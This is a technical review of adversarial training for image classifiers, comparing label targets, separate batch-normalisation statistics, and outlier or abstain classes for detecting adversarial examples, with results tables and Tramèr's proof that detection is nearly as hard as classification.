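At the usual budget, the average similarity between two classes rose to 0.28 at the best epoch and fell to 0.10 by the last. CAS hardly changed between the best and last epochs at 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, or when training used a teacher's labels at the usual budget. The drop also appeared on CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet and in a vision transformer, which has a very different design. In single-step training, robust accuracy can suddenly collapse to near zero, and CAS fell to 2.1 when this happened.

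The two quantities fall together, but this doesn't show that losing shared features causes the overfitting. A network that memorises its training images might lose shared features as a side effect. CAS is also not a reliable guide to robustness, since the network at the usual budget had a higher CAS at epoch 10 than at the last epoch but was 5.6 points less robust. Whether similarity drops also depends on how one measures it. When the study compared every pair of images from two classes instead of the class averages, the similarities stayed near zero throughout training. The drop reappeared when it compared each image only with the most similar image in the other class.

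### A three-class model of shared features

The study supports its hypothesis with a model of three classes. Each class $i$ has its own feature $x_{E,i}$, and each pair of classes shares a feature, where $x_{C,j}$ belongs to the two classes other than $j$. A feature that an image's class possesses has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the other features are zero. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to each of its two shared ones:

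$$f_i(x) = w_1 x_{E,i} + w_2 \sum_{j \neq i} x_{C,j}$$

Training minimises the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, under the worst attack, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The attacker lowers the features that the image has by $\epsilon$ and raises the others by $\epsilon$. The highest wrong logit belongs to whichever rival shares the stronger feature with the image, and the stronger of two such random features exceeds their mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average. Working this through gives the average loss

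$$-(\mu - 2\epsilon)\,w_1 - \left(\mu - 2\epsilon - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)w_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

In the first theorem, the weight on a class's own feature stays positive for every budget $\epsilon$ below $\mu/2$, but the weight on shared features drops to zero once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\epsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}(\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, $\epsilon_0$ is 0.36. This matches the finding that models use shared features less at larger budgets.

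By the next theorem, dropping them lowers the chance that the correct logit beats a given rival class's logit under attack. That chance rises as $w_2$ grows from zero to $w_1$. In the same example, at a budget of 0.4, it rises from 65.5% to 71.4%.

But a correct answer has to beat both rivals at once, and by the same calculation the chance of that falls from 65.5% to 57.4%. It falls because the outcome now depends on the weaker of the two shared features, whose average after the attack is $\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. This is negative exactly when $\epsilon$ exceeds $\epsilon_0$, so a small weight on shared features lowers robust accuracy in exactly the cases where training removes them. In this model, training with one-hot labels drops the shared features when they stop being useful, so the model does not support the hypothesis it was meant to illustrate.

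The last theorem covers soft labels. It replaces the teacher with label smoothing, which is equivalent here because the two wrong classes are interchangeable. With a smoothing share $\alpha$, the threshold rises to

$$\epsilon_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu}{1-\alpha} - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

which is 0.41 in the example for a share of 0.1. Smoothing rewards the network for raising the wrong logits a little, and shared features do that. The theorem thus shows that soft labels keep shared features in use, though not that keeping them helps. In real training, plain smoothing and a teacher are not interchangeable. The comparison by Yu and colleagues found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 7.5 points from the best epoch to the last with copied labels, by 3.9 with smoothing and by only 0.3 with a teacher. The model also varies the budget and not the length of training,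 so it has no counterpart to the network learning shared features first and dropping them later.

### Shared features and clean accuracy

The study of cross-class features measures how much a model relies on features shared between classes when it classifies attacked images. This is a separate issue from the complaint that copied labels force clean and attacked images onto the same features. The three-class model leaves out non-robust features, so it contains no features that only clean images could use.

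The loss of shared features does not explain the loss of clean accuracy either. CAS is much lower in ordinary networks than in robust ones at their best epoch, yet ordinary networks are far more accurate on clean images. This comparison is rough because the study used clean images to measure CAS in ordinary networks. Clean accuracy also tends to rise during the epochs in which shared features disappear. In Wu and colleagues' PGD baseline, it rose from 82.52% at the best epoch to 83.77% at the last, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.81% to 43.19%.

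The results for LBGAT are more relevant to the complaint about clean features. LBGAT ties the robust network's output on an attacked image to a clean network's output on the original, a stricter requirement than sharing a one-hot label. Yet on the wide network it lost 3.3 points less clean accuracy than TRADES, which suggests that the loss doesn't come from requiring the same answer for both images. However, two networks can produce the same logits from different features, so LBGAT's robust network may not use the clean network's features at all.

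## The same label with separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Besides changing the target, LBGAT sends clean and adversarial images through two different networks, and some researchers think this separation matters more than the label. They blame the network's normalisation layers, which have to handle both kinds of input at once, whereas Wang and colleagues blame the shared label. If these researchers are right, adversarial images can keep the labels copied from the clean images.

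### How batch normalisation mixes the two kinds of image

Most networks in this debate contain batch normalisation layers. Each layer of such a network produces many channels, and each channel records how strongly one pattern appears in the image. During training, batch normalisation takes the values $x$ of one channel across the whole batch, measures their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and outputs

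$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The mean and standard deviation are the layer's statistics. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are parameters that the network learns like any other weight. The layer keeps running averages of its statistics and uses them at test time, so the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that adversarial images produce larger running means and variances than clean ones. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on adversarial ones. A batch with half of each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.66. After normalisation (leaving out $\gamma$ and $\beta$), the clean values have a mean of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60,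 and the adversarial values have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.21. Normalising each group with its own statistics would give both a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Xie and Yuille trace mixed batches to Goodfellow and colleagues, who in 2015 put clean images and their adversarial versions into the same batch. Kurakin and colleagues later recommended batch normalisation for adversarial training on ImageNet, and replaced some of the clean images in each batch with adversarial ones. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues uses only adversarial images, so its training batches aren't mixed, but the network then normalises clean test images with statistics from adversarial ones.

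Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16 pixel levels. Their attack took 2,000 steps towards a random wrong class. Every row below uses one-hot labels, and each adversarial image has the same label as its clean original.

| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | One set | 78.9% | – |
| Adversarial | One set | 62.3% | 39.2% |
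| Both | One set | – | 20.9% |
| Both | Two sets, adversarial one at test | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both | Two sets, clean one at test | 79.3% | – |
| Both | Group normalisation | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Group normalisation computes its statistics within each image, so it can't mix statistics from different images. It restored robustness as effectively as two sets of layers did, as expected if mixed statistics were the problem.

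In another experiment, Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to ordinary training. The filters learned with copied labels were evidently still good at recognising clean photographs. Xie and Yuille don't report this network's accuracy under attack, but later experiments suggest that it would be very low.

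### AdvProp

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which adds an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers to raise clean accuracy. For each clean batch, AdvProp generates an adversarial batch by running PGD on the network with the auxiliary layers in place of the main ones. It then passes the clean batch through the main layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones, adds the two losses, which use the same one-hot labels, and updates the shared weights. At test time it discards the auxiliary layers.

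The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy for a training budget of 4 levels. The middle column is for models trained on both clean and adversarial images with one set of layers.

| Network | Ordinary training | Both kinds, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

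On the ResNets, separate layers turned a loss of 1.4 to 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 to 0.8. They mattered much less for EfficientNet-B7, a large and more accurate network, which gained 0.6 points even with shared layers. For the smallest EfficientNet, separate layers added 0.9 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that a large enough network can learn one representation for both kinds of image.

Adversarial examples with copied labels can therefore make a network more accurate on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the label itself does the damage. However, the budget was small, and the resulting network is probably not robust to attacks. Xie and colleagues give no accuracy under attack and report robustness only on images that no attacker has altered. For EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp lowered the error score on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images from 59.4 to 52.9,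 and raised accuracy on a set of unusually hard photographs from 37.7% to 44.7%. The robust ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench*, which are meant to withstand attacks with a budget of 4 levels, have clean accuracies between 50% and 84%, all below the 85.2% that AdvProp reached in 2019.

### Statistics or learned parameters

A second set of normalisation layers adds a second set of statistics and a second scale and shift for every channel. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separated the effects of the two on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. When clean and adversarial images shared both, robust accuracy dropped to almost zero by the end of training. With two full sets of layers it stayed above 34%, and it was about the same when only the scales and shifts were separate.

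They also found that group normalisation with a shared scale and shift lost its robustness, unlike in Xie and Yuille's experiment. They attribute the difference to their attack, which could succeed with any wrong class and was therefore stronger than one aimed at a random class.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller version of this test on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on equally weighted clean and adversarial images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and copied labels throughout.

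| Statistics | Scale and shift | Set used at test | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | – | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Separate | Separate | Adversarial | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Separate | Separate | Clean | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Shared | Separate | Adversarial | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Separate | Shared | Adversarial | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
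| Separate | Shared | Clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |

The fully shared network looks about as robust as the others under PGD but collapses under AutoAttack, a typical sign of gradient masking. Xie and Yuille listed small datasets and small budgets as exceptions where mixed batches do no harm, but the evidence for those exceptions predates AutoAttack.

Separating either the statistics or the learned parameters (scales and shifts) restored most of the robustness at this budget. At 16/255, separating only the learned parameters gave 23.43% under AutoAttack, as good as separating both, while separating only the statistics gave 10.64%. The last row of the table looks best, with 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% under AutoAttack from a single configuration, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 was zero.

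Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also doubt that clean and adversarial images differ much in distribution. Xie and Yuille had compared the statistics of the two sets of layers, but each set also had its own scales and shifts, which change the values that reach later layers. When both kinds of image passed through the same scales and shifts, their statistics were almost identical. In an ordinary network, the difference was no larger than random noise of the same size produces, although the noise lowers accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6% and an attack lowers it to zero.

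They conclude that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and needs some separate weights for each. As evidence, they tested a network with shared normalisation but two final layers. At 16/255, the final layer trained on clean images reached 91.43% clean accuracy, and the one trained on adversarial images reached 16.50% under AutoAttack. On this view, separate normalisation lets one network switch between two classifiers, but neither is both accurate and robust.

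### Gradient conflict and the one-sided remedy

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, want a single classifier that is accurate and robust. They start from a loss with three parts:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}(z, z')$$

The first two parts classify the adversarial and clean images with the same one-hot label. The third pulls together $z$ and $z'$, the network's internal representations of the clean and adversarial image. (Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights in the loss, not parameters of a normalisation layer.)

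Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. Waseda and colleagues compared the gradient of the classification losses with the gradient of the distance. The cosine similarity was near zero, and more than 40% of the network's parameters were in conflict. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and would differ in sign about half the time.

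Their next experiment is more convincing. Training can shrink the distance by moving the adversarial representation towards the clean one or the clean one towards the adversarial one. If the clean value is 1 and the adversarial value is 3, minimizing an ordinary distance pulls both towards 2, which corrupts the clean value. The conflict became strong when Waseda and colleagues kept only the pull on the clean representation, and it mostly disappeared when they kept only the pull on the adversarial one.

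They fix this with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as a constant when computing the gradient of the distance. In the example, the target stays at 1 and only the 3 has to move. The clean value may still shift because both values come from the same weights, but training no longer shifts it to reduce the distance.

They also use separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. During training, clean images pass through auxiliary layers and adversarial images through the main layers. At test time, all images use the main layers. AdvProp assigns the two sets of layers the other way round. The table shows the effect of each change on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

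| Stop-gradient | Split normalisation | ResNet-18 | Gradient similarity | Wide 34-layer | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93% / 46.50% | 0.06 | 86.25% / 41.17% | 0.03 |
| Yes | No | 82.47% / 45.21% | 0.68 | 86.60% / 42.04% | 0.31 |
| No | Yes | 84.35% / 47.96% | 0.14 | 87.13% / 47.31% | 0.01 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51% / 49.30% | 0.59 | 88.27% / 47.98% | 0.23 |

Reducing gradient conflict did not reliably improve results. On ResNet-18, the stop-gradient alone removed nearly all the conflict but slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. On the wide network, split normalisation alone added six points of robust accuracy while the gradient similarity stayed at 0.01. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient lets clean and adversarial representations drift further apart, which makes shared statistics worse, so it helps only when the normalisation layers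 are separate.

The full method, AR-AT, adds a small network that predicts the clean representation from the adversarial one, applies the distance at several layers, and sets the loss weights automatically. These are the results for a wide 34-layer network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.33% | 51.75% | 57.61% | 26.88% |
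| LBGAT | 88.19% | 52.56% | 68.17% | 26.92% |
| AR-AT | 90.89% | 50.77% | 72.51% | 24.18% |
| AR-AT with averaged weights | 90.06% | 54.03% | 72.37% | 27.31% |

Waseda and colleagues averaged weights over training only for their own method, AR-AT. Weight averaging often improves robustness by itself, so the third row is the fairer comparison with LBGAT. In that row, AR-AT is 2.7 points more accurate than LBGAT on clean CIFAR-10 images but 1.8 points less robust. On ResNet-18, without averaging, AR-AT is 2.8 points more accurate on clean images and equally robust.

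### Changing the target and the normalisation together

AR-AT trains on adversarial images with the copied label, yet on the wide network it has higher clean accuracy than LBGAT, which gives its robust network no one-hot label. Waseda and colleagues think LBGAT works because its second network has its own normalisation layers and keeps the two sets of gradients separate, not because its labels are better.

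To test this, they rebuilt TRADES with split normalisation and a stop-gradient, and added a copied-label loss on the adversarial images, which TRADES doesn't have. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 48.54% to 48.58%. LBGAT reached 85.50% clean accuracy and 49.26% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy for the rebuilt version was only 82.13% without the stop-gradient and 80.90% without split normalisation. Several things changed at once, but adding the copied label did not prevent a gain of more than four points in clean accuracy. This agrees with Cui and colleagues' finding that adding the copied label to LBGAT left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

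Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead changed the target and kept all the normalisation shared. At 16/255, they added a term that pulls the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images together, much like the second term of TRADES. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly better than with two sets of normalisation layers, while clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. Separate statistics are therefore not necessary for robustness.

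The two goals also compete when the label and the network stay the same. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the conflict between the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses grows with the attacker's budget. This may partly explain why AdvProp works with small budgets.

For every batch, *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes one gradient from clean images, one from adversarial images, and one from adversarial images with the model's weights slightly perturbed, all using the same one-hot labels. It takes a small trial step along each, measures how the margin on the adversarial images changes, and solves for the best mixture of the three gradients. The coefficients must add up to 1 but may be negative.

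The coefficient of the clean gradient was negative in 58% of batches in the first epoch and soon in nearly all of them. When Ye and colleagues set the coefficient by hand on CIFAR-10, the trade-off was easy to see.

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

The program's objective is the margin under attack, so it does not directly protect clean accuracy. Its updates usually kept a positive component along the clean gradient because the adversarial gradients partly point the same way. Allowing larger coefficients raised PGD accuracy from 56.51% to 59.23% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.25% to 49.96%, below the 51.07% of ordinary weight perturbation. On CIFAR-100, the mildest setting added 3.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points under AutoAttack.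 Ye and colleagues changed neither the labels nor the normalisation layers, so their results show a conflict between clean and robust accuracy but not which of the two makes it worse.

### Which statistics to use at test time

The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues has two full sets of batch normalization layers. It reaches 94.91% clean accuracy with the clean layers and 46.19% accuracy under AutoAttack with the adversarial ones, but not both at once. Choosing the right set requires knowing in advance whether each image has been attacked, and *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that we have no oracle to tell us. That paper removes the layers instead, but Rebuffi and colleagues report that this weakens the network against stronger attacks.

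The safe choice is to use the adversarial layers for everything. In AR-AT on ResNet-18, they give 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% under 20-step PGD, while the clean layers give 92.84% and 1.98%. An attacker will always exploit the clean layers if the defender uses them, so the extra five points of clean accuracy help only a defender who doesn't expect attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) similarly trains its networks almost entirely on adversarial images after a warm-up phase and keeps the resulting statistics.

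Most of the difference comes from the learned scale and shift. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues kept the adversarial scale and shift but recomputed the statistics on clean images, accuracy under AutoAttack changed only from 46.19% to 46.55%. With the clean scale and shift, accuracy was zero whether the statistics came from clean or adversarial images. The statistics must still match the scale and shift, because combining the adversarial scale and shift with the statistics stored in the clean layers gave only 9.16%.

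Rebuffi and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet that uses the same parameters for clean and adversarial images, except for one input vector of 768 numbers out of 86 million parameters. With the clean vector, the network reached 83.56% clean accuracy, against 82.64% for ordinary training, but only 0.01% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255. With the adversarial vector, it reached 77.69% clean and 49.87% robust accuracy. A weighted average of the two vectors gives a single classifier with accuracies in between, and shifting the weight toward the adversarial vector smoothly raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training reached 76.88% clean and 56.19% robust accuracy, so the network was about six points less robust than that at its most robust setting, and less than one point more accurate on clean images.

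The network could also measure fresh statistics on each test batch. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) tried this on handwritten digits with a network trained on clean images, and accuracy under an iterated attack rose from 7% to 69%. But every image in the batch had been attacked, which makes defense easier. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) warns that fresh statistics can do harm when a batch mixes several kinds of image. Fresh statistics also make each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) exploits this by perturbing some images in a batch so that the shared statistics push other images, which carry a trigger, towards a class the attacker chooses.

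## One extra class for all adversarial examples

Separate normalisation layers help at test time only if the defender can tell whether an attacker has changed the image. An older proposal builds this detection into the classifier by adding one output class for all adversarial examples, whatever their original class. On CIFAR-10, the label of an attacked cat then puts probability 1 on an eleventh class and 0 on "cat". Nobody has to decide how much the attacked image still resembles a cat, and the network is free to recognise clean cats by features that an attacker can reverse. The drawback is that the system gives no answer when it detects an attack.

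### The outlier class

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, called this extra class an outlier class. They argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would get them right, and that a network can learn to tell them apart.

They measured it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two sets of images, the MMD is the largest difference between the sets in the average value of any function from a given family. The table gives values for sets of 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

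| Change to the digits | MMD from the training digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Single-step attack, budget 0.07 of the pixel range | 0.281 |
| Single-step attack, budget 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels | 0.140 |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel | 0.100 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 |
| Blurring | 1.021 |

The distance grows with the perturbation, but it is largest for images that nobody attacked. A large distance therefore shows that the images are unusual, but not that they are adversarial.

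Grosse and colleagues also ran a statistical test 200 times on random samples. For most attacks, 50 adversarial examples were enough to distinguish them from clean data every time. The saliency-map attack on MNIST required 100, and for the decision-tree attack even 500 were too few. The test applies to a whole set of images and can't identify which ones were attacked, so the outlier class is used for that.

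Grosse and colleagues first train a network on clean images and attack it. They then train a second network on batches that are two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial, with all the adversarial examples labeled as the outlier class. Unlike adversarial training, the method doesn't recompute the attacks as the second network changes. The table shows results on MNIST for attacks on the second network.

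| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Rejected as outlier | Correct digit | Wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | Single-step, budget 0.28 | 99.91% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Saliency-map | Saliency-map | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |
| Saliency-map | Single-step, budget 0.4 | 98.45% | 0.22% | 1.33% |
| Single-step | Saliency-map | 9.63% | 0% | 90.37% |

Clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The last row is worrying because a network trained only on single-step attacks rejected fewer than a tenth of the examples from another method, so it had learned features of one attack rather than a general property of adversarial examples. On a dataset of Android malware, the single-step attack fooled the network about 92% of the time with or without the outlier class.

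In the same year, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, proposed a graded version. Their extra class, NULL, gets a probability $p$ that grows with the perturbation. To set it, they attack validation images and take $p$ to be the share that the attack can flip with a smaller change. The rest of the probability follows an ordinary smoothed label, in which the true class has a share $q$:

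$$t_{\text{NULL}} = p, \qquad t_y = q(1-p), \qquad t_k = \frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{K-1}$$

With ten digits, $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.6$, the label gives 0.6 to NULL, 0.36 to the true digit and 0.004 to each other digit. Accuracy on clean digits was 99.46%, compared with 99.35% for an ordinary network. On German traffic signs it was 97.37%, compared with 97.77%. Hosseini and colleagues considered only attackers who cannot see the network's parameters and so craft their images on a substitute network. None of those images fooled the digit network, and fewer than 10% fooled the traffic-sign network. The images that succeeded had medium-sized perturbations, too large for the network to keep the original class and too small for it to choose NULL.

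### Attackers who know about the class

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including the outlier class, which they retrained on examples from a stronger attack. On MNIST, it then caught nearly all the images from an attacker who didn't know about it. It caught none from an attacker who did, and his changes to the images were only slightly larger than before. The extra class is one more output of the network, so an attacker can avoid it just as he avoids the correct class. On CIFAR-10, the detector did badly even against an attacker who didn't know about it. The MMD test also failed on sets of images from the stronger attack. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the result in a footnote and add that such attacks take more computation.

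Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, offer a reason for these failures. In the output of a network's last layer, adversarial examples cluster among the clean images of the attack's target class. An attacked 3 that the network classifies as an 8 sits among the real 8s, so no rule based on distance in that space can separate them. Joe and colleagues train the network to move adversarial examples into a separate cluster, and report that this lowers the worst-case success rate of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 by up to 27% compared with earlier detectors.

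*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves an ordinary ResNet-18 unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives little probability to the class that the classifier chose. With thresholds set to reject about 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the verifier caught 39% of attacks at 8/255 that were designed against it. Four older kinds of detector caught less than 1% of attacks designed against them. When the limit was on the total squared change to the image, the verifier caught only 2.7%.

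The verifier has no outlier class. It trains on adversarial examples labelled with their original class, with the labels smoothed by 0.05, so this is adversarial training with almost unchanged copied labels. Its detection collapsed without this part of the training. The most robust detector here therefore depends on the kind of label that the extra class was meant to replace.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

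The extra class is better established in provably robust training, which replaces the attack with a calculation covering every perturbation within the budget. The simplest calculation is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take, computes the range for each unit in the next layer, and continues to the logits. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the check may fail on a safe image, but it never passes an unsafe one.

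An earlier method by Sheikholeslami and colleagues adds an abstain class $a$ and counts an image as safe if every perturbed version gets either the correct class $y$ or the abstain class. For every wrong class $k$, this requires

$$\min_{x'} \max\left(z_y(x') - z_k(x'),\; z_a(x') - z_k(x')\right) \ge 0$$

If a perturbed cat has logits of 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 4 for abstain, it passes. With 1 for abstain it fails. The training loss has three parts:

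$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{abstain}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{clean}}, \qquad L_{\text{abstain}} = \max_{\delta} \min\left(\ell(x+\delta, y),\, \ell(x+\delta, a)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, and the minimum keeps only the smaller of the losses for the two acceptable answers. If the network gives an attacked cat image a probability of 0.3 for cat and 0.5 for abstain, the second part of the loss is 0.69 (for abstain) instead of 1.20 (for cat). The first part, $L_{\text{robust}}$, is the usual adversarial loss with the copied label, so this method supplements the copied label.

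Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, argue that one abstain class is too few. In their example, real data cluster around 0 on a line and adversarial data around −10 and 10. A simple linear network with one abstain output can split the line at only one point, so it misses one adversarial cluster and misclassifies at least 34% of the points. A second abstain output allows a split on each side of the real data, and the error falls below 1%.

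Multiple abstain classes tend to duplicate one another, which Baharlouei and colleagues call model degeneracy. On CIFAR-10, ten abstain classes did worse than one, and they fixed this by penalizing any abstain class whose average contribution falls below a threshold. Another layer could merge several abstain classes into one, but each layer widens the guaranteed ranges, so more images can be verified when the classes stay separate.

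The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last row of each group uses β-CROWN, a slower and tighter calculation that splits the problem into cases.

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Interval bounds, no abstain class | 49.49% | 31.56% |
| 8/255 | One abstain class | 44.40% | 36.37% |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes | 43.28% | 38.55% |
| 8/255 | Several, checked with β-CROWN | 43.28% | 42.45% |
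| 16/255 | Interval bounds, no abstain class | 31.03% | 21.88% |
| 16/255 | One abstain class | 33.63% | 32.08% |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes | 33.75% | 35.43% |
| 16/255 | Several, checked with β-CROWN | 33.75% | 37.19% |

At 8/255, using several abstain classes instead of one gained 2.2 points. The other 3.9 points came from the better calculation, which wasn't used for the network with one abstain class in this comparison.

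At 16/255, verified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy because a clean image that the network rejects counts as an error in clean accuracy but as safe in verified accuracy. The network must be rejecting at least 3.4% of the clean test images. If verified accuracy also required the network to classify the clean image correctly, it could not exceed 33.75%.

Baharlouei and colleagues also report that a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 succeeded on 60.29% of images, for a network with almost the same clean accuracy as the one in the table. That is above 57.55%, the limit β-CROWN gives for any attack. The two numbers must come from different networks or different ways of counting, so the β-CROWN gain is somewhat uncertain.

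These networks are small, and guaranteeing their robustness lowers their accuracy. The ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained with PGD and copied labels is far more accurate on clean images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than any verified accuracy in the table. It doesn't reject any inputs, but its robustness is not proven.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that there is a limit to how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. He calls a detector robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every perturbed version within the budget $\epsilon$, either gives the correct class or rejects the input. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never rejects, has at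 least the same clean accuracy, and is robust on at least as many images at a budget of $\epsilon/2$.

Suppose the detector is robust at 8 pixel levels. The classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker has moved by at most 4 levels from a clean image of a cat, $x$. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and returns the class the detector assigns if the detector accepts the image. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's class.

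The search always finds an image, because the clean cat image is within 4 levels of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 levels from $\hat{x}$, and so at most 8 from the clean cat image. The detector is robust at 8 levels, so the only class it can assign to that image is "cat". By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

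The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so the theorem doesn't produce a usable classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, while the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied classifiers much more robust than the best known. One of the 12 was the outlier class of Grosse and colleagues. Its reported robust accuracy of at least 98% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5 implies a classifier with at least 98% at 0.25, where the best had 94%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector.

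Detection could still be easier because it needs less computation, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Tramèr doubts it, because adversarial training seems to be limited by data rather than computation. The constructed classifier uses the detector unchanged and needs no more training images. So if a separate class made robustness easy to learn from 50,000 photographs, robust classification at half the perturbation budget would be learnable from the same photographs.

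The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at 4 levels, rejecting every image that has a differently classified image within 4 levels gives a detector robust at 8. The detector also rejects clean images near a boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. An extra class therefore roughly doubles the budget a model can withstand. Certified results agree closely with this. Tramèr compares a certified detector that reaches 37% at 8/255 with a certified classifier that reaches 39% at 4/255. The detector reaches 32% at 16/255, and the classifier reaches 33% at 8/255.

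Limits on classifiers also imply limits on detectors. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues, under which a classifier must give up clean accuracy to gain robustness, holds for any detector at twice the budget. (Tramèr writes half the budget, but his theorem implies twice.) In the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues use, where an attack leaves no trace, the bound holds for detectors even at the original budget.

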